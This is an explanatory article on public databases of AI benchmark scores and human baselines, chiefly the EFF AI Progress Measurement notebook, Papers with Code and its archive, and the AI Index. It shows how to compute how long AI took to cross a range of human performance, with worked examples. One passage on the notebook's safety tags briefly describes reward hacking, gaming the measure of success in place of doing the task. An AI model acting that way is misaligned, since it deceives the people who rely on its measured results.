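# Public databases of AI performance and human baselines, and how traversal times are calculated from them

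## What a traversal time is and what data it needs

A traversal time is how long AI systems took to get from a low level of human performance on a task to a high one, for example from a chess beginner's level to a world champion's. To calculate it, researchers need the scores of successive AI systems on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and data on how well people do on the same benchmark. Four public sources hold such data.

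*Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (2017), by Eckersley and Nasser, is the AI Progress Measurement notebook of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. EFF maintained this Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes text, code and charts, only during 2017. It drew on blog posts, specialist websites, review articles and, where those ran out, research papers. Papers with Code, a website for machine-learning research, started in 2018 and joined Facebook's AI research arm in late 2019, as the news site DevClass reported. Meta closed it in July 2025, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026). It offered leaderboards, which rank systems by their scores on one benchmark, and Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* still holds a copy of the data behind them. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) produces the AI Index, a yearly report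 with charts that has followed the field since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Epoch AI (2024), a research organisation, opened its benchmarking hub in November 2024 with two benchmarks and has added others since. The hub is an online database that combines Epoch AI's own test runs with results from outside sources, and anyone can download it as plain tables.

People want traversal times because they disagree about how soon strongly superhuman AI would follow AI of ordinary human ability. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, asked how long it would take to get from normal-human-level AI to Einstein-level AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that the "village idiot" and Einstein are close together on the scale of possible minds. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, some people argue from this that AI would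 need little development effort to get from one to the other, so progress around human level would look very fast. Grace expected slower progress, partly because chess programs took about four decades to go from beginner level to Kasparov's level.

The discussion post *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* links the breadth of human cognitive ability to the time between AI capable enough to matter to the economy and AI capable enough to endanger human existence. If that period is long, developers can find and fix the faults in one generation of systems before a much stronger one arrives. A traversal time on one benchmark is only indirect evidence about the length of that period, because it covers a single task rather than AI capability in general.

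### Benchmarks, records and human levels

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as test data and a metric that together represent some task or ability, and that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's research centre, adapts this definition to allow for tests that involve people. The metric is the quantity that a score measures, such as the percentage of questions a system answers correctly. Some metrics rise as systems improve, while others, such as error rates, fall. Chess and Go usually have no test dataset, and a rating earned against opponents serves the same purpose.

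The state of the art (SOTA) on a benchmark is the best score that any system had reached by a given date. The record history lists each score that beat every earlier one, along with its date. It excludes the many other scores that a leaderboard normally contains, which never set a record.

A record history rises in uneven steps. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) sorted 1,079 record histories from Papers with Code by shape, each with at least five entries over at least a year. Of these, 460 were closest to steady growth, 378 came close to their final level early and then flattened, and 241 stood still for a long time and then jumped. So a person who has only two dated scores cannot safely assume a smooth climb between them.

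A human baseline is a benchmark score that represents human performance. It may be measured, estimated or assumed, and one benchmark can have several, such as one for untrained volunteers and another for experts. The human range is the span between a stated low level of human performance and a stated high one.

Both levels need to be stated because the traversal time depends on them. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) reports that Go programs took six months to go from never having won a professional game to beating the world's best, but twenty years to get there from a level below that of children playing under a heavy handicap. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than thirty years from human beginner to superhuman play. These figures can all be correct because they start from different human levels,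 so a traversal time for Go is almost meaningless without its starting level.

### The calculation

Call the low human level L and the high one H. For any human level x, the crossing date t(x) is the first date on which the record history reaches x. If higher scores are better, that means the first score at or above x; for an error rate, it means the first score at or below x. Then:

traversal time = t(H) − t(L)

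In an invented example, a benchmark is scored as the percentage of questions answered correctly. Untrained people get 60% and experts get 90%, so L = 60% and H = 90%. Five systems have held the record.

| Date | System | Score | Human level newly reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | A | 41% | |
| June 2014 | B | 58% | |
| September 2015 | C | 66% | L (60%) |
| January 2018 | D | 84% | |
| May 2020 | E | 93% | H (90%) |

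System C is the first at or above 60%, so t(L) is September 2015. System E is the first at or above 90%, so t(H) is May 2020. The traversal time is four years and eight months. The definition uses actual scores, so t(L) is the date of System C even though a straight line from B to C would pass 60% in the autumn of 2014.

If the example had a figure for experts but none for untrained people, the record would still give a crossing date of May 2020, when it reaches 90%, but a traversal time could not be calculated without a starting date. Much published material has the same gap. The AI Index chapter *Technical Performance* (2026), by Stanford HAI, plots the best model of each year as a percentage of one human baseline per benchmark, so that 105% means a score 5% better than the baseline. A reader can find the year in which a line passes 100%, but not how long it spent within the range of human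 scores before that.

The blog Freedom to Tinker (2018) draws the same situation in an idealised form: the human error rate stays constant, the AI error rate tends to fall exponentially, and the two cross at a time t*. Add a second human line to that picture and a traversal time follows from simple algebra. If the AI error rate halves every h years, then

traversal time = h × log₂(human error rate at L ÷ human error rate at H)

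On the invented benchmark, the human error rates are 40% and 10%, a factor of four, so the error rate must halve twice during the traversal. On an exponential curve through the scores of A and E, the error rate halves about every two years and eight months, which would make the traversal time about five years and four months. The traversal time calculated from the dated scores was eight months shorter. Real scores improve in steps that do not follow the curve, so the formula is best used for rough checks.

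If both human figures are restored but systems A and B are removed, as if the database had opened in 2015, the first entry is C, at 66%, which is already above L. An earlier system may have passed 60% in 2014, or in 2005. The table shows only that the crossing happened by September 2015, which is an upper bound on t(L), so the traversal time was *at least* four years and eight months. If C is also removed, this lower bound falls to two years and four months, though the history of AI is unchanged. The Go figure of more than thirty years is also a lower bound, because AI Impacts could determine only that AI reached beginner-level play some time before 1987.

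Data can also be missing at the top of the range. Without system E, the record stops at 84% and t(H) lies somewhere after January 2018. Later results usually settle the date, but not always. A benchmark may reach saturation, meaning that top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems, and the practical maximum can be below 100%. Ott and colleagues point out that even the best possible model might never score 100% on a test set that contains mislabelled examples. If the expert level on such a benchmark is set at 100%, t(H) may never occur.

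### What a database must supply

Calculating a traversal time requires a metric that stays the same, dated scores that go back to weak early systems, and at least two levels of human performance measured under the same conditions.

If the invented benchmark had switched to harder questions in 2017, system D's 84% would not be on the same scale as system C's 66%, and the human scores would apply only to the old questions. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition, had this problem every year. It was a somewhat easier version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Eckersley and Nasser charted its scores but warned that the metric was not stable, because the questions had to change each time. They suggested that the organisers also put each year's questions to the most successful entrants from earlier years, which would link one year's scale to the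 next.

The calculation needs at least three dated scores: one below L, one between L and H, and one at H or above. With only B and E, the record jumps from 58% to 93%, so both crossing dates fall in May 2020 and the traversal time comes out as zero. Of the 3,765 computer vision and language processing benchmarks that Ott and colleagues took from Papers with Code, only 1,935, or 51%, had results from three or more dates, and even those results may not fall in the three required ranges.

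Gaps in the middle of the record can also distort the traversal time. A missing result can only move a crossing date earlier. Moving the first crossing earlier lengthens the traversal time, while moving the second earlier shortens it. If the database missed a system that scored 62% in November 2014, the true traversal time on the invented benchmark was five years and six months. If it instead missed one that scored 91% in February 2019, the true time was three years and five months. The error can go in either direction, so nobody can correct for an incomplete record by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

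Human levels are often the hardest data to find. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* set out to find how long machines took to go from the worst performance to average human skill, and from there to superhuman skill. It then switched to a different question, mostly for practical reasons, one of which was that researchers had tested some programs only against expert humans, which gives H but not L. Trustworthy upper levels are scarce too. Ott and colleagues wanted to set a ceiling for each benchmark from a standard such as expert human performance, but found no such curated data for the vast majority of benchmarks.

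Both human figures also need to come from tests run under the same conditions. Suppose the experts on the invented benchmark had a time limit while the untrained people took as long as they liked, as the volunteers did in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). If the extra time raised the untrained score from 60% to 70%, System C would no longer reach L. The crossing date would move to January 2018, and the traversal time would halve, from four years and eight months to two years and four months.

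To judge whether two levels are comparable, a reader has to know who took each test and how. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for the chemical and biological tests that AI developers run on their models, a developer that cites a human baseline should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how it recruited them, the testing conditions, and any important differences between the human and AI tests.

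## The EFF AI Progress Measurement notebook of 2017

Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser released EFF's notebook on 20 June 2017. In *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, Eckersley presented it as a pilot project to separate real progress in machine learning from hype. Nobody kept a good single list of the best results in the field, and EFF wanted to know for which types of AI it should start addressing legal, political and technical safety questions. According to InformationWeek's *Calling All Machine Learning Researchers*, Eckersley wrote the launch post with an EFF colleague, Gennie Gebhart.

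Eckersley and Nasser took ideas and data from eight older collections. Rodrigo Benenson had gathered results in computer vision and Gabriel Synnaeve in speech recognition, and the Swedish Computer Chess Association had published ratings of chess programs. Qi Wu and colleagues had surveyed tests in which a system answers questions about images, and Eric Yuan had compared datasets for reading comprehension. The other three collections covered a wider range of subjects. They were a set of progress measurements by Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, and Sarah Constantin's blog post *Performance Trends in AI*, which charted performance in games, image and speech recognition, translation and other language tasks.

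Constantin first concluded that progress in image recognition was slowing down, but withdrew the claim in a correction to the post. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as it nears that limit. On a logarithmic scale of error rates, the best results on ImageNet, a large image recognition contest, improved at a roughly steady pace from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012.

Eckersley and Nasser hoped that a coalition of organisations would turn the notebook into a self-sustaining community effort, but that did not happen. EFF now labels the page as archived and warns readers not to treat it as up to date. If the notebook's best score on a benchmark is below the human level, AI may well have passed that level in 2018 or later.

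### How the notebook arranges its data

The notebook has four layers. A problem is a broad ability, such as playing abstract strategy games. A subproblem is a simpler case of the problem, or something a system must manage first. A "metric" is roughly a benchmark. A measurement is the score that one system achieved at one time. For example, the problem "Abstract strategy games" has a subproblem called "Playing abstract games with extensive hints", which includes the metric "Computer Chess". One measurement under that metric is 2725, for IBM's Deep Blue on 11 May 1997.

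One test can appear as several benchmarks. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a reading test, has one entry for exactly matching answers and another for a score that gives partial credit. Eckersley and Nasser also wanted each entry to show what software can learn to do from particular training data, so they split bAbI, Facebook's set of simple reasoning questions, into a version with 1,000 training examples per task and a version with 10,000. The best systems answered 93.6% of questions correctly on the smaller version and 99.7% on the larger one, and only the larger one counts as solved.

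Near its end, the notebook prints every benchmark, marked "SOLVED", "not solved" or "?". In a copy from about August 2017 by Eckersley and Nasser, the marks are as follows.

| | Solved | Not solved | ? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 2600 video games | 46 | 12 | 0 | 58 |
| All other benchmarks | 15 | 15 | 41 | 71 |
| Total | 61 | 27 | 41 | 129 |

By this count, almost half of the benchmarks had been solved, but three quarters of the solved ones were Atari games. Of the 71 benchmarks outside Atari, 15 had been solved.

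Eckersley and Nasser set a few of the marks by hand. Federated learning, a way to train a model on private data without collecting it in one place, is marked as a solved benchmark, although it is a technique and has no scores. For ordinary tests, the mark seems to depend on whether the best score has reached a target, and "?" probably means that the benchmark had no target. The marks have no dates, so crossing dates still have to be taken from the scores.

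The notebook has three tags for rating problems against human ability. "agi", for artificial general intelligence, means most capable humans can do the task. "super" means the very best humans or human organisations can do it, and "verysuper" means neither can at present. Eckersley and Nasser called human performance "a very arbitrary standard", though a familiar one. In the August copy, 27 problems had the "agi" tag, two had "super" and none had "verysuper".

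These tags cannot serve as L and H in the calculation of a traversal time, although they look like a low and a high human level, because they apply to whole abilities, rest on judgement and have no scores attached. Eckersley and Nasser gave the "agi" tag to a problem about learning human goals because most people learn ethics from those around them. They did not give it to the problem of avoiding reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task, because people are only partly resistant to it, and they cited addiction as an example.

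### Human levels and their basis

The notebook records human-level performance as a target, a number that belongs to a benchmark and appears as a line across its graph. The file taxonomy.py defines what a benchmark entry can contain. Most of the data is in separate files by topic, such as data/vision.py and data/language.py, but a few benchmarks are defined in the notebook itself. Readers can trace a target's origin by finding the benchmark's definition and following any source given there.

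The notebook's main limitation for calculating traversal times is that it allows only one target per benchmark, so it can supply L or H but not both. The graphs can also mislead. When Eckersley and Nasser drew two benchmarks on one graph, they sometimes left out the second target line, as they did when graphing two years of an English–German translation test. A reader might then apply the remaining line to both sets of scores.

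The notebook's text explains the basis of only a few human figures, and their quality varies a great deal. For recognising instrumental music, it gives human performance as 99% correct because there are known examples of possible confusion. This is a reason to put the figure below 100%, but 99% is not a measured result. It may also not be comparable with the AI scores, which measure precision, the share of tracks labelled instrumental that really are instrumental. In the dataset, 11% of tracks are instrumentals and 89% are songs. If a listener classified 1,000 of these tracks and was right about 99% of each kind, they would correctly label about 109 of the 110 instrumentals but also mislabel about 9 of the 890 songs, giving a precision of 109 out of 118, or 92%. The best system in the notebook scored 82.5%, which is below both figures, but a later system scoring 95% would have passed a human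 baseline of 92% and fallen short of one of 99%.

The human baseline for predicting text comes from a 1951 experiment by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. He measured how well people can guess what comes next in a piece of English and arrived at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, where a lower number means better prediction. These are the lower and upper bounds of one estimate, not the scores of an expert and a beginner. Eckersley and Nasser add that later studies, from 1978 and 1998, gave results around 1.3 bits and much higher for some texts, because the answer depends on the text. The AI scores come from the Hutter Prize, a modern text compression contest, so people and machines did not work on the same material. The best AI score was 1.313 bits in October 2016, slightly worse than Shannon's upper bound. The gap is so small that the choice of text could easily decide whether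 AI had reached the human level.

For Atari games, the difficulty is that scores depend heavily on the starting position. Researchers vary the start in two ways so that a system cannot simply memorise a sequence of moves. In games labelled "noop", the player does nothing for a random number of moves, up to 30, at the start. Games labelled "hs" begin from a position sampled from 100 games played by expert humans. The dueling network, a system from November 2015, scored 4,461 on Alien with "noop" starts and 1,487 with "hs" starts. On Amidar it scored 2,355 with "noop" starts and 173 with "hs" starts.

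The notebook lists both kinds of score in one table per game, so anyone who builds a record history should separate them first. The human score must also come from the same kind of start as the AI scores it is compared with. According to Constantin, Atari researchers compared their systems with a professional playtester, and set the scale so that random play scored 0% and the playtester 100%. A target based on this playtester represents skilled play, but there is no reason to think it is the best that humans can do, and it doesn't show how well beginners play.

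### Entry and dating rules

Contributors could add results through GitHub, a website for sharing code. Eckersley and Nasser mainly asked for results that were at or near the best when published, but they also welcomed other notable ones. Users therefore have to extract the record history from the tables.

The dating rule covers papers with several versions, which are common among preprints. If a result is the same in every version, the contributor uses the date of the first. If a later version improves the result, the contributor enters the original score with the original date, or enters both results if both are of interest. This is a good rule for crossing dates because it dates each result to when it first became public.

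Eckersley and Nasser admitted that, for about the first 100 measurements, they had not carefully checked which version of a preprint first included the result. They asked contributors to link to a specific version once they had confirmed it was the first, so that entries without a version number would stand out for checking. The August copy held 1,636 measurements, so those early ones were about 6% of the total.

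Merged data is probably a bigger source of error than those 100 entries. The notebook used a table to convert conference and journal names into dates, and a conference can take place months after a preprint appears. Other dates look like placeholders. In the table for MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, 24 of the 50 results are dated 1 July, including all 17 from before 2010. Most of the speech recognition results fall on the 23rd of a month, and the Swedish chess ratings are all dated 31 December. If 1 July stands for an unknown day in the year, a crossing date can be wrong by six months in either direction, and a traversal time between two such dates can be wrong by up to a year.

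Merging also created duplicates. Deep Speech, a speech recognition system from the Chinese company Baidu, is listed twice with the same 12.6% error rate on the same test, dated 7 December 2014 and 23 December 2014. On the Stanford reading test, two pairs of different systems have identical results to three decimal places on both scoring rules, which suggests copying mistakes. One of these pairs shares the top score in the August copy.

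The meaning of a date also varies between tables. In the Atari tables, a score from a retest of somebody else's older system has the date of the retest. In the instrumental music table, three scores are dated 2013 and 2014, but the dataset comes from a 2017 paper, so those dates can only be when the methods were published. A record history for that benchmark would show AI at 29.8% in 2014, nearly three years before that result was published.

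### Gaps in the coverage

The notebook's archived page still includes a log of results from Benenson's vision collection that the import script did not bring in. The log lists 34 skipped results on Pascal VOC, a set of tests for finding objects in images, from papers published between 2010 and 2014. All 34 use mean average precision, a metric the script apparently could not handle. The log also lists five results on recognising body poses as not yet imported. Pascal VOC does not appear in the notebook's list of benchmarks, so a user who saw only the tables would not know that the data existed.

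Some of the notebook's records begin too late, and others omit strong systems. Its MNIST table starts in 2002 with an error rate of 0.56%, but Constantin's post has results from 1998, when the best systems had error rates of 0.7% to 0.8%. The ImageNet table has only one entry for 2014, with an error rate of 7.4%, and omits Google's GoogLeNet, for which AI Impacts cites an estimate of 6.8% on a sample of the images.

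Go is a more serious case because it comes up so often in arguments about the speed of AI progress. The notebook marks Go as solved but displays no Go scores. A routine near the end graphs any ungraphed benchmark with more than two scores, and in the August copy it produced no graphs. Go must therefore have had at most two scores, which is too few to calculate a traversal time.

Of the 57 problems in the August copy, 34 had no benchmark, including learning from a single example and knowing when an answer is uncertain. Eleven problems were tagged "safety". Between them they had five benchmarks, all for detecting pedestrians, and a note in the code lists the results for those five as still to be imported. The notebook therefore had no scores on safety, one of the subjects EFF had most wanted to follow. Atari games supplied roughly two thirds of all the measurements. When users asked why a dataset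 was missing, Eckersley and Nasser replied that "there are a tiny number of us and this is a large task!"

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2017), in *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*, used the notebook to calculate the rate of progress in 16 categories of AI and estimate which occupations AI was affecting. They set the rate to zero where EFF had little or no information about past progress, which treats missing data as a lack of progress. Traversal time calculations should treat progress as unknown where there are no records.

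### Using the data now

The notebook's data is available as progress.json, a structured text file in the project's GitHub repository. The notebook's export code writes a list of problems, with the benchmarks under each problem and the scores under each benchmark. It copies all their properties, including tags, "solved" marks and targets, except that it reduces a benchmark's scale to the label on its graph. Readers can check that label, such as "% error" or "% correct", to see whether higher or lower scores are better. Much of the content is data not covered by copyright, and the rest has a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with attribution and under the same terms.

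Chess is among the best records in the file, with 38 ratings from 1984 to 2017. The ratings use the Elo system, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Suppose L is 1800, the level of a good club player, and H is 2700, the level of a top grandmaster. These levels come from outside the notebook. The first program in the file to reach 1800 is Mephisto Amsterdam, with 1827 at the end of 1985, and the first to reach 2700 is Deep Blue, with 2725 in May 1997, so the traversal time is about eleven years and four months.

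Deep Blue's rating, however, comes from Quora, a website where members of the public answer questions. Nearly all of the other early ratings come from the Swedish association, and on its list the first program above 2700 is Chess Tiger 14.0, with 2709 at the end of 2001. Without Deep Blue, the traversal time becomes sixteen years. Leaving it out may be reasonable, because Elo ratings from different pools of players are not on the same scale. For example, the notebook lists a rating of 2995 for the program Rybka 1.1 in May 2006, taken from one list, and a rating of 2902 for its successor, Rybka 1.2, that December, taken from the Swedish list.

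## Papers with Code leaderboards and what survives of them

According to Coursera, Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor founded Papers with Code to make machine-learning research easier to find and use. Its leaderboards took in the data from EFF's notebook and became a much larger record of AI scores. The site used a program called *sota extractor* to copy results from other public collections. The program's documentation lists EFF's notebook as a source, along with NLP-progress (a hand-made collection of language-processing results) and the official leaderboards of several benchmarks. So if the same score appears in both EFF's notebook and Papers with Code, one may be a copy of the other, including any mistakes.

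### One leaderboard for each task, dataset and metric

*AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020), which Stojnic and Taylor co-wrote, defines a leaderboard as a combination of a task, a dataset and a metric. One example is image classification on ImageNet, scored by top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a system's first guess is right. A result adds a value to that combination, such as 0.844 for EfficientNet-B7. That system's top-5 accuracy, which allows five guesses per image, was 0.971 and belongs on a different leaderboard. Because each leaderboard uses one metric, users can compare its scores over time without converting them.

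The archived data is labeled inconsistently. On Papers With Code 2, a community website that now displays the data, the *Question Answering* page lists both "EM" and "Exact Match" as metrics for SQuAD1.1, the first version of the Stanford reading test. These are the same metric, so a person who collects scores under one name may miss records under the other. Some datasets also appear under two tasks with identical scores, which inflates any count of leaderboards. Some leaderboards give accuracy as a fraction, such as 0.847, and others as a percentage, such as 86.

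Each leaderboard page had a graph of scores against dates, with a line through the successive records, and a table that ranked all the results. The table also had a flag for results that used training data beyond the benchmark's own training set. The flag is useful because a jump in the record may come from more data rather than a better method, but contributors applied it inconsistently. For the development set of SQuAD1.1, the part whose answers are public, Papers With Code 2 lists five sizes of Google's T5 model from one paper, and all but T5-Large have the flag. Two versions of Google's BERT also lack it, although their names include "TriviaQA", a different dataset.

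Inconsistent flags can change a crossing date. Suppose the human level on this test were 88%. With all results included, the record passes that level in June 2019, when XLNet scored 89.7%. If a user removes every flagged result, the best remaining score is T5-Large's 86.66%, so the record never reaches the human level. That score would also be removed if T5-Large had the same flag as the rest of its family.

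### Volunteers and automatic extraction

Anyone could add results, including those from their own papers. Kardas and colleagues considered adding results laborious and error-prone, and more than 33,000 machine-learning papers appeared on the preprint server arXiv in 2019. They therefore built AxCell, a program that extracts results from papers. The site used it to help people enter and check scores.

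AxCell works from a paper's source text in LaTeX, a typesetting language, because tables are hard to recover accurately from a PDF. It first picks out the tables that report results, then labels each cell in them as a dataset, a metric, a model from the paper, a model from earlier work, or something else. For every number, it searches the row, column, caption and rest of the paper for words that indicate which leaderboard it belongs to. It discards weak matches and keeps only the paper's best result on each leaderboard.

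AxCell was not accurate enough to work alone. When Kardas and colleagues tested it on papers that people had already annotated for the site, only 37.4% of the complete results it extracted were right, and it found 23.2% of the annotated results. In practice, a person selected a number in a table, AxCell suggested five leaderboards, and the person chose one. Given correctly labelled tables and hand-picked search terms, AxCell included the right leaderboard among its five suggestions for 97% of results in semantic segmentation (dividing an image into labelled regions) and 85% in speech recognition.

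AxCell reads only tables, so it misses scores that appear only in a sentence or a graph. It also ignores the scores that a paper quotes for earlier systems. This keeps an old score from getting a new paper's date, but it means that an old system is included only if somebody processes its own paper. Kardas and colleagues' collection of papers starts in 2007. Volunteers probably had to add weak systems from before then, which are often needed to date the start of a traversal. They probably had to add human scores too, because AxCell collects scores only for models that a paper introduces.

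Many leaderboards had very few results. The annotated papers in Kardas and colleagues' test data supplied 5,406 results for 2,295 leaderboards, an average of about 2.4 each. Calculating a traversal time requires at least three, though these papers were only part of the site.

### Human scores as ordinary rows

Papers with Code had no separate place for a human baseline. In the *sota extractor* format, each row of a leaderboard has a model name, a paper title, a link to the paper, the paper's date, links to code and model files, and the scores. The format has no field for a target like the one in EFF's notebook, and none to show that a "model" is a group of people. Contributors who wanted to record a human score added a row with a name such as "Human" in the model column.

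The table below shows three leaderboards with a human row and one without. DocVQA tests whether a system can answer questions about images of documents, GQA tests whether it can answer questions about photographs, and Hateful Memes tests whether it can recognise hate speech in captioned pictures. The figures come from three pages on Papers With Code 2 (*Visual Question Answering (VQA) on DocVQA test*, *Human* and the SQuAD page) and from HyperAI's *Visual Question Answering On Gqa Test2019*, which appears to be a copy of the old leaderboard.

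| Benchmark | Metric | Name of human row | Human score | Date of paper | Best AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA, test set | ANLS | Human | 0.9436 | 1 July 2020 | 0.916 |
| Hateful Memes | ROC-AUC | Human | 0.8265 | 10 May 2020 | 0.911 |
| GQA, test set | Accuracy | human | 89.3% | No paper linked | 76.04% |
| SQuAD1.1, development set | Exact match | None | None | None | 90.06% |

The GQA row has no paper, but its origin is easy to find because *GQA* (2019), which introduced the dataset, gives the same 89.3% for human performance. Missing papers are a bigger problem in the AI rows. The 19 AI systems on HyperAI's first page have names such as "270", "Wayne" and "Single", and only four have a paper. On HyperAI's *Question Answering On Squad11*, nine of the first 20 systems have no paper, including ANNA, which has the highest exact-match score. The only date in the row format is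 the paper's date, so many results without a paper cannot go into a record history until somebody finds their dates elsewhere.

The leaderboards also had few human results. Papers With Code 2 lists 91 results under the name "Human", but they come from only 12 datasets, while the site had 406 benchmarks for question answering alone. Of the 91 results, 64 come from nocaps, an image captioning test that has eight versions with eight metrics each, and 68 have no date.

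A search for "Human" misses some human scores because contributors used other names. Papers With Code 2's *Human Performance* page has six more results from two datasets. One is BIRD, which tests whether a system can turn a question into a database query. Its human score of 92.96% is under a separate metric whose name ends in "(Human)", so a user who looks only at the AI systems' metric will not see it. The other is a set of puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. People solved 285 puzzles, but the human row gives no total from which to calculate a percentage. The row also has the flag for extra training data, which means little for people.

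Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, is a rare case with two human scores, 56.9% for "Human" and 90.9% for "Human Expert", which could serve as L and H. No AI system on the leaderboard had reached H, so the archived data can at most give a crossing date for L. Readers still need the original paper to learn who the two groups were.

Papers With Code 2 lists 54 AI results for SQuAD1.1's development set, from August 2016 onwards, but no human results. The record is long enough to calculate a traversal time, but both human levels have to come from another source.

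### Errors that human rows can cause

Storing people as models can produce wrong records when a program calculates them automatically. On DocVQA, the human row has the date of the paper that introduced the dataset, and no AI system on the leaderboard beats it. A program that sorts all the rows by date and keeps each new best score therefore finds only one record, "Human", in July 2020. Without that row, it finds seven, starting at 0.665 in July 2020, jumping to 0.8672 that December, and then rising in five smaller steps to 0.916 in July 2024. Papers With Code 2 has this problem and marks the human row as state of the art.

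The DocVQA human baseline also seems to be in the wrong column. The leaderboard's metric is ANLS, which gives partial credit for answers that are almost spelled correctly, but 94.36% is the human *accuracy*, the share of questions that people answered exactly right. ANLS can't be lower than accuracy for the same answers, because exact answers earn full credit and near misses can only add to the total. The human ANLS was therefore at least 0.9436 and probably higher, so a system that scored 0.95 would beat the listed human score without necessarily matching people.

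Whether AI had passed the human baseline on Hateful Memes depends on the metric. A system called RA-HMD reached a ROC-AUC of 0.911, well above the human 0.8265. ROC-AUC is the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen hateful meme a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. On the separate accuracy leaderboard, though, the human score of 84.7% was still the best in the archived data.

The AI scores on this benchmark are also inconsistent. The abstract of *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the accuracy of the best existing methods as 64.73%, but the archived results for the same paper list 69.5% for a system called Visual BERT COCO. A revised version of the paper could explain the difference. If so, the leaderboard has attached a later score to the date of the first version, 10 May 2020, and any crossing date based on it would be too early.

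### How the site closed

A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News (2026) said they had handled Facebook's 2019 purchase of the site and then managed the team. They wrote that the company, now called Meta, had abandoned the site's original mission and let it "rot".

Papers with Code closed on 24 July 2025, according to Coursera. The next day Julien Chaumond, co-founder and chief technology officer of Hugging Face, announced a partnership with Meta to replace the site. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. Many users seem to have had no warning. According to a post on CSPaper, a forum for computer science researchers, people first noticed on 26 July that the old address led to GitHub. It now leads to Hugging Face's list of trending papers. The leaderboards are not there, according to Codesota, which offers a competing service.

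The closure removed the search function and the graphs. It also removed the interface that let other programs query the data, as Codesota's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* notes. The shared data can no longer be corrected, so someone who finds a human score in the wrong column can fix only their own copy.

### Getting the data now

The data survived because the site had always made it free to download. Papers with Code (2019) offered five files, regenerated daily, covering papers with abstracts, links between papers and code, evaluation tables, methods, and datasets. The archive on Hugging Face has copies of all five from the end of July, so they should hold the leaderboards roughly as they stood at closure. Hugging Face lists the licence as CC-BY-SA 4.0, which lets anyone reuse the data if they give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms.

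The file to download for traversal times is evaluation-tables. Hugging Face lists about 2,250 rows, which are probably tasks rather than leaderboards or results. In the *sota extractor* format, tasks contain datasets and each dataset contains a table of results. Tasks can also contain subtasks, and datasets can contain subdatasets, so a script that reads only the top level will miss many leaderboards.

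Before calculating anything, a user should move the human rows to a separate list, however they are labelled, and merge duplicate metrics. They should also check whether a higher score is better, because the documented format has no field for this. It also has no fields for who entered a result or when. A suspicious score can only be checked against the paper, if the row lists one.

Browsable copies are quicker to use, but their contents differ. For SQuAD1.1's development set, Papers With Code 2 lists 54 results and OpenCodePapers, another copy, lists 55, with 50 in common. The four results found only on Papers With Code 2 also appear on its *Open-Domain Question Answering on SQuAD1.1 dev* leaderboard, which covers a harder version of the test in which a system has to find the relevant passage itself. The five found only on OpenCodePapers have an F1 score, which gives partial credit, but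 no exact-match score.

The copies also differ on the date of a system called R-NET. Papers With Code 2 gives neither a paper nor a date for it, while OpenCodePapers links it to a paper from 1 July 2017. R-NET's 71.1% was below the record by then, so the missing date does not affect the record. A missing date for a system that set a record could move a crossing date by months. It is safer to work from the archived file and use the copies to look for information the file lacks.

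### The 2026 relaunch

In May 2026 Niels Rogge, who works on open-source software at Hugging Face, launched a new Papers with Code at a different address. Rogge said on Hacker News that AI agents read the papers and generate the leaderboards, and that "for now" Rogge personally verifies the results. Human reviewers also checked AxCell's output, but the agents do more of the work than AxCell did. Rogge has not published an error rate for the agents comparable to AxCell's.

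Niels Rogge (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, reported about 3,000 results after the first week. That was fewer than the 5,406 in Kardas and colleagues' 2020 test data, which covered only part of the old site. Rogge was adding results gradually, starting with models that work with Transformers, Hugging Face's software library. A leaderboard on the new site can show several metrics together, such as a speech recognition system's error rate and speed. The site accepts results from blog posts and code repositories as well as papers, which is useful for recent models because developers do not always publish a paper when they release one.

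The new site is much less useful for older records. At launch, Rogge had processed only high-impact papers already known to hold the state of the art, such as those for the language models Qwen 3.5 and 3.6. This quickly produces a good list of today's best systems but leaves out the weaker ones that came before them. A leaderboard that starts with Qwen 3.5 may begin above the expert level, and then it can't be used to date either crossing.

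A record that runs from the 2010s to the present has to combine the Papers with Code archive with newer results. Before joining the two, researchers should compare the scores of a system that appears in both. If the scores differ, the test questions or the scoring rule may have changed, and an apparent crossing of a human baseline after July 2025 could be a result of the join.

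## The Stanford AI Index and its human-baseline chart

The AI Index team at Stanford picks a few dozen benchmarks, graphs them and comments on the trends, whereas Papers with Code tried to hold every result. The team published nine editions between 2017 and April 2026, so readers can often find the year when AI passed people on a well-known benchmark. Because most of the graphs have only one human line, the AI Index is mainly a source for t(H).

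### From milestone lists to human lines

The first edition, in 2017, listed milestones at which AI had reached or passed human performance, with a year and a short description for each. The list included Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 and Go in 2016. The evidence ranged from matches against champions to a comparison with dermatologists on photographs of skin cancer.

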